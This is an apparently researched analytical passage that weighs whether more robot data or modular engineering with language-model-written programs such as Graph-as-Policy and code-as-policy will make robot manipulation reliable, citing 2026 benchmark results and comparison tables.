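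There is good reason to think robot models need less data, because most VLAs start from a web-trained model and robot data only have to add what the web lacks. The Open X-Embodiment experiments showed how much this web training matters. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much robot data a larger web-trained model can save. They varied the size of the model that interprets images and text from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, and kept the design of the network that outputs motions the same. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest model succeeded in 87.8% of attempts after 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model needed 50 demonstrations per task to reach 85.6%.

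The larger model also did better on a real robot, plugging in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts while the small one managed 4 of 10, though ten attempts each is very few. It still needed robot data, and its success rate on a simulated kitchen benchmark rose from 30.7% with 30 demonstrations per task to 54.9% with 100. But a better starting model gave a fivefold saving in data, so the amount of text used to train ChatGPT is a poor guide to how much robot data a VLA requires. The 100,000-year figure is best read as a measure of how little robot data there is, not as a forecast.

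### How varied are 160,000 tasks?

Hours of data also don't measure variety. Goldberg co-wrote the Open X-Embodiment paper, but at ICRA 2026 he said that most of its 160,000 tasks come down to one simple task, picking up an object and putting it on another. The most common words in the task descriptions are "pick", "move" and "push", according to Leiphone's account of his talk.

The paper largely supports his view, since most of the skills that O'Neill and colleagues list are forms of picking up and putting down. Khazatsky and colleagues counted 217 verbs in the collection, or about one for every 740 "tasks". They preferred to count verbs because counting verb-object pairs often exaggerates the variety of behaviour. They counted only two verbs in the 130,000 trajectories of Google's RT-1 dataset, one of the sources in the pool. DROID has 86 verbs in fewer trajectories.

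Still, 217 verbs describe more than one task, and the rare ones may matter disproportionately. Picking up many different objects is also harder than Goldberg implies in his summary, and he built Dex-Net and Ambi on that problem. His criticism is a good reason to distrust the figure of 160,000, but it also applies to his flywheel, since a fleet of parcel sorters records even fewer kinds of behaviour.

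### Waymo and Tesla

Goldberg uses driving as an example of data falling short. In the same talk, he estimated that Tesla has about nine billion miles of driving data, roughly 50 times as much as Waymo. Yet Waymo often does better on measures such as how frequently a human has to take over from the software. He said friends at Waymo had told him their cars learn from a lot of data but also contain a lot of conventional engineering.

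At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, nine billion miles is about 34,000 years of driving. By Goldberg's measure, Tesla has already closed a large part of the data gap for this one skill. If data alone were enough, its cars should be well ahead of Waymo's.

But the companies differ in more than data and engineering. Waymo's cars carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and Goldberg concedes that lidar may explain the difference. The cars also drive only in certain cities, and remote staff guide them when they get stuck. Most miles are uneventful, so not every mile driven provides a useful training example. The comparison shows that a company with less data can be ahead, but not that GOFE is the reason.

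### The case for data

Goldberg gave the opposing view a prominent hearing by moderating a debate at ICRA 2025 in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), an account of the debate, appeared in *Science Robotics* on the same day as his editorial. Animesh Garg, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data, and Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park for models. They were defending assigned positions, as Grassmann (2025) explains in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, and all six personally favoured some mixture of the two.

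Rus's argument is the most awkward for Goldberg. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, she said that folding laundry or working safely beside a person involves things nobody can describe from first principles, so robots have to learn them from experience. If she is right, GOFE can start a data flywheel only for jobs that engineers already know how to model, such as sorting parcels. Robots that do those jobs may not progress to housework by small steps.

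Tedrake described robots that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the demonstrations grew to cover more tasks, the robots began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. He compared this to what happened in language and vision once datasets became large. Garg argued that on complex tasks researchers have to collect data and experiment first, and that elegant models can come later.

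On the other side, Billard argued that data are necessary but not sufficient, and that only data containing something new are worth adding. Park objected to the computing costs and to rare failures, which can be catastrophic even if a robot handles more than 99% of cases. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". These are reasons to want models as well as data. Only Billard's point directly concerns whether larger datasets will keep improving robots, and the 2026 results can be used to test it.

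In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's robotics team avoided slow teleoperation by collecting data without a robot. People carried out tasks with handheld grippers fitted with cameras, which record motions that a robot's gripper can copy. Goldberg's editorial does not discuss this method. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton writes that two inventions made collection easy, this method and ALOHA, a set of inexpensive arms for teleoperation. Paxton used to favour modular methods and now thinks that data will solve robotics "eventually", a word Goldberg also uses.

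To measure the effect of more data, the Xiaomi team trained versions of a 5-billion-parameter VLA on different shares of about 20,000 hours of these recordings. The team then gave every version the same further training on data that included real robots. It tested them on four jobs, including storing shoes and packing a bag, in rooms and with objects absent from the training data.

| Handheld-gripper data | Success rate |
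|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

This is strong evidence that more data make robots more capable in unfamiliar places, and performance was still improving at the largest amount tested. It is also evidence of diminishing returns, since the first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points and the last 10,000 added six. The four jobs were in the training data, and only the rooms and objects were new. On RoboDojo, a deliberately difficult set of simulated tasks, the full model succeeded in 13.9% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the best earlier model.

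A robot that fails one time in four is far less reliable than what a warehouse would pay for. Goldberg told Scallan that every further improvement gets harder as success approaches 100%. Success rates in the Xiaomi experiments are well below the level needed to test whether more data will overcome that difficulty.

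## How does he propose to combine learned models with engineering, and does it work?

Conventional engineering can supply some of the reliability that learned policies still lack, but people have to assemble and tune it for every new job. Goldberg's 2026 systems hand much of that work to a language model. In *code-as-policy*, an approach from 2022, a language model writes the program that controls the robot. The program calls ready-made functions, some of which run trained networks and some of which use conventional methods such as inverse kinematics. To lift a red cube, it might outline the cube in a camera image, locate it with depth data, calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper there, close the gripper and raise the arm. An engineer can read such a program and correct a single line, which isn't possible with a VLA's weights.

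Goldberg told Scallan that Max Fu, then a doctoral student in his lab, drew his attention back to the idea in late 2025.

### How well do language models program robots?

Earlier code-as-policy systems often gave the model functions such as "stack objects in order", which already contain much of the solution. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how much the models could do without that help. The team, from Berkeley, NVIDIA, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, built an environment of 187 simulated tasks and tested 12 language models on seven of them, including wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. Seven of the researchers also wrote programs for these tasks, using the same functions as the models, and their programs had an average success rate of 88.5%.

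No model matched the human-written programs in a single attempt, and the models succeeded less often as Fu and colleagues replaced the ready-made functions with more basic ones. The comparison favours the people, who could test and debug their programs first. The models did better when they could read their program's output and try again. Adding camera images made them worse, but adding a separate model's written description of what had changed in the scene helped.

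Fu and colleagues built these lessons into an agent, CaP-Agent0. It receives the written descriptions, uses nine helper functions drawn from earlier successful programs, and merges nine candidate programs into one at each turn. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks with only basic functions to call.

They also used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, rewarding it when its programs succeeded in simulation. On a real Franka arm, its success rate rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking cubes, with 25 attempts at each task. Human-written programs scored 92% and 84%. The skill carried over to the real robot because the model had learned to combine functions that exist in both settings, rather than to turn simulated images into motions.

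Scores were much lower on broader sets of tasks. LIBERO-PRO alters a standard set of simulated tasks, LIBERO, by swapping objects or changing the instruction. With objects swapped, CaP-Agent0 averaged 20% and π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, averaged 25%. With instructions changed, CaP-Agent0 averaged 16% and π0.5 under 1%. In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CaP-X on 16 simulated household tasks of two to fifteen steps each. CaP-X scored 5.0% and π0.5 scored 7.5%, while their own system reached 27.5% at best. Their system combines the two approaches differently, using a vision-language model to choose among learned skills that it retrains on its own recordings.

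### Graph-as-Policy

CaP-Agent0 keeps calling language models while the robot works. Graph-as-Policy (GaP), a project of Berkeley, NVIDIA and Bosch, does the programming in advance, for a narrower class of jobs that Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) call *variational automation*. In these jobs the robot repeats one task, such as sorting parcels or making coffee in a café, but the objects vary in shape and position. Variational automation lies between fixed automation, such as spot welding, where the robot repeats identical motions, and generalist robotics, where it does many different tasks in changing surroundings.

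GaP writes the program as a graph. Each node does one job, such as locating an object or planning a movement, and declares what type of data it takes in and puts out. The connections pass results between nodes or choose the next step according to a condition. GaP seeks the graph with the highest average value of

J = w₁S + w₂Φ,

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, Φ is *throughput* (the success rate divided by the time per attempt), and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts.

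One of the test tasks is making popcorn: the robot turns on a stove, puts a pan of popcorn on the burner, waits, and turns the stove off. GaP handles it in five steps:

1. One agent splits the written task into parts, such as turning the knob and picking up the pan.
2. Other agents build a small graph for each part from a library of 51 skills, and the first agent joins them together. Software checks that every connection carries the right type of data.
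3. GaP builds a simulation from 3D models of the objects and runs the graph on many versions of the task in parallel, with the pan in different places. It records where everything was before and after each node, and what touched what.
4. The agents use these records to find the causes of failures. They can change a setting, rewire the graph, rewrite a short script or swap one skill for another. GaP rejects any change that reduces success or speed on 100 new versions of the task.
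5. When the results stop improving, a computer at the robot runs the finished graph without the agents.

The first popcorn graph succeeded in 33% of simulated attempts. It could turn the knob but not reliably pick up and place the pan. The records showed that the gripper was not touching the pan, so the agents supplemented the learned grasping network with a simpler method that fits a box around the object. They then set the vision software to find the handle instead of the whole pan, and adjusted where the pan came down on the burner. Success rose to 94% after at most two and a half hours of simulation.

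### What happens when the objects move

In the simulated grocery test, the robot has to find a named item and put it in a basket. Chen and colleagues compared GaP with π0.5 and MolmoAct2, another VLA, both fine-tuned on LIBERO recordings, in which the objects hardly move. They also tested combinations in which GaP moved the wrist camera over the item and then the VLA took over. Each figure is the share of 100 attempts that succeeded.

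| Method | Standard positions | Shifted within a 20 cm square | Item and basket swapped | Item and another object swapped | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| π0.5 with GaP | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| MolmoAct2 with GaP | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| GaP | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

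The VLAs handled small shifts fairly well but mostly failed when objects changed places. This suggests that they relied more on where the item had been in training than on what it looked like. This weakness may come from the LIBERO recordings as much as from VLAs in general. The test does not show how a VLA would do after training on more varied positions, so it is poor evidence against collecting more varied data.

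Moving the camera first roughly doubled π0.5's score and tripled MolmoAct2's when all the changes were applied. But it made both models worse at the standard positions, and neither combination beat GaP alone in any column of the results. For picking up groceries, GaP's other skills could do everything the VLA did, and do it better.

### Real robots and an expert's graph

On a real Franka arm, GaP filled grocery orders in 25 of 25 attempts, packed 28 of 30 items and made popcorn in 18 of 20 attempts. TiPToP, a planning system from another group, managed 8, 10 and 0. These physical trials did not include a VLA. Part of GaP's lead comes from its skill library. In simulation, TiPToP's score on grocery orders rose from 24% to 53% when it used GaP's skills for vision and grasping.

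GaP also plugged in USB-C cables in 121 of 130 attempts (93%) with a UR5 arm. It had four skills to arrange: lining up with the port, touching it, inserting the cable and pulling it out. The insertion skill tries points on a small grid to find one where the plug advances more than 3 mm under less than 10 newtons of force. Errors add up over a long job, and when the robot had to fill all seven ports in ascending order, it completed only two of five runs without a failure.

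The test closest to Goldberg's aim compares GaP with a human engineer. In a simulated factory task, two arms lift a crate by narrow slits, turn it over and put it on a washing machine. GaP's graph failed in seven of 150 attempts and an expert's hand-built graph in two. Both took about three minutes a crate. GaP therefore came close to the expert's performance without the expert's labour.

These results depend on GaP being given the layout of the workplace, the range of possible starting positions and 3D models of the objects at the start. A factory can often supply all of these, but a household robot would have to do without them. The researchers also designed the benchmark tasks themselves, nearly all of which consist of picking things up and putting them down.

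GaP still depends on large datasets. Many of its skills are networks trained on them, including SAM 3, which outlines objects, and GraspGen, which proposes grasps. The language models that write the graphs depend on large datasets too. GaP mainly avoids the need for new recordings of robots doing each task, the kind of data Goldberg considers scarcest.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither reliability nor speed has reached industrial levels. Twenty-five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 11%. Their standard for speed is 500 units an hour, but a single pick-and-place on the real robot took 67 seconds on average, or about 54 an hour. In simulation, self-learning aimed at speed raised the rate for grocery orders from 50 to 124 an hour.

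### Harder tasks from the same lab

Goldberg's lab has since published a more demanding test. In *VABAR*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) set six simulated tasks at two levels of difficulty, with 30 versions of each. They compared graphs written by people with graphs that GaP generated from the same skills. They also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the skill library. Both GaP and Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.

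| Task (success at easier / harder level) | Human-written graph | GaP | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting tools | 47% / 34% | 27% / 13% | 0% / 0% |
| Hanging tools | 87% / 82% | 33% / 10% | 17% / 10% |
| Meshing gears | 100% / 90% | 70% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| Packing syringes | 87% / 63% | 33% / 12% | 0% / 0% |
| Inserting a cable | 87% / 30% | 37% / 23% | 0% / 0% |
| Routing a cable | 47% / 47% | 37% / 13% | 3% / 0% |

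GaP did worse than the human-written graphs in every case. Both used the same skills, so the difference comes from how the skills were chosen, set and combined. The human-written graphs also failed often, so the skills limit what any graph can do. The results depended on the simulator too, which is a concern for any method that rehearses in simulation. The human-written graph for the harder cable-routing task scored 47% in one simulator and 5% in another.

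*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap between agents and people. It reports about 28,000 simulated trials in 631 configurations of nine tasks. The team again came from Goldberg's lab, Bosch and NVIDIA, so this is not an independent test. In one part, different language models wrote programs for five of the VABAR tasks at the easier level, using skills that experts had written for those tasks. The models revised the programs twice after receiving the results.

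| Model | First program | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 41% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38% | 44% |
| Human-written programs | 82% | – |

Models that started at about the same level ended far apart, so writing a plausible program and repairing it are different abilities. GaP averaged 42% on these five tasks in VABAR, close to where Opus 5 started here. Revision can evidently close much of the gap. Opus 5 nearly tied with the human programs overall, but did better at routing cables (76% to 47%) and much worse at packing syringes (45% to 90%).

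The agents had difficulty with the syringe task, in which the robot has to put a 150 mm syringe through a 55 mm opening. Without the expert skills, 17 of the agents' 19 first programs carried or released the syringe lying flat across the opening. People had programmed the robot to turn the syringe upright in a clear space and to treat it as part of the moving arm when checking for collisions. The agents usually added a fixed safety margin or another attempt instead.

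More detailed reports of what went wrong raised the agent's success rate in the tool-hanging task. When the agent received only the final outcome, it kept changing the last movement, although the real mistake was that it had misjudged the position of the wrench's ring earlier. It succeeded in 7% of attempts. With a report on each skill in turn, it succeeded in 90%. This supports Goldberg's case for modular systems.

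### Tests by other groups

The worst result for GaP comes from Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*. In their method, a general-purpose agent controls the robot throughout the task, taking new pictures and writing new code. They adapted GaP to their robot, ran both methods with GPT-6 Astra, and compared them on two assembly tasks and on building a pyramid of blocks.

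| Task | GaP in simulation | GaP on the robot | Agent as Policy on the robot | Agent's mean time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling two pairs of parts | 8/25 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 9 minutes, $4.47 |
| Assembling four pairs of parts | 1/25 | 0/10 | 8/10 | 37 minutes, $16.62 |
| Building a pyramid | 3/25 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 22 minutes, $11.69 |

GaP's simulated runs failed when its vision software did not recognize an object or when GaP could not find joint angles that would reach the target, and its graphs had few ways to recover. Jia and colleagues were proposing a rival method and adapted GaP themselves, so they may not have got the best out of it. But the object positions varied within a fixed workspace, which is the kind of variation GaP is meant to handle. GaP also scored low in simulation, so its problems began before the graphs reached a real robot.

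Keeping the agent in control gives the robot a chance to recover, but it costs more per item than any warehouse would pay. A faster version cut the four-pair assembly to under eight minutes and $3.82, which is still far slower than seven seconds a unit.

Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *TAMPAgent*. In nine simulated kitchen tasks, a mobile robot had to find an apple, sometimes behind other objects or in a fridge, and put it on a plate. GaP succeeded in 61.1% of attempts, ordinary code-as-policy in 57.2%, and their own planning method in 77.2%. GaP did reasonably well given that finding hidden objects in a kitchen goes beyond variational automation.

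However, its lead over ordinary code-as-policy is small enough to be due to chance, with 180 attempts each. In the GaP team's tests, replacing the graph with free-form code cut success to zero. Those tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, while Mishra and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra. The graph may therefore matter less as language models improve.

The best outside evidence for writing the program in advance comes from *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), which describes a system that does not use GaP. The ACE-CaP team had Claude Opus 5.5 develop programs mainly on the real robot. Claude could ask a person to guide the arms through a movement, or build a simulation to answer a particular question. The team then froze each program and ran it 30 times without Claude. Across eight tasks, including uncapping a bottle and packing shoes, the programs succeeded in 221 of 240 attempts (92.1%). Each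 program took 1 to 2.25 minutes on average.

The team also compared ways of developing a program to plug in a charger. The program developed only on the real robot succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, and the one developed with simulation available whenever the agent chose to use it succeeded in all 30. The program refined entirely in simulation before moving to the robot failed every time. The simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind spots at close range, and the robot could not even grasp the plug.

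GaP also refines its graphs in simulation before moving to the robot, yet its popcorn graph fell only from 94% in simulation to 90% on the robot. The charger experiment shows that refining in simulation first can go badly wrong when the simulated sensors differ from the real ones, but it used only one development run for each approach, so it does not show that the method generally fails.
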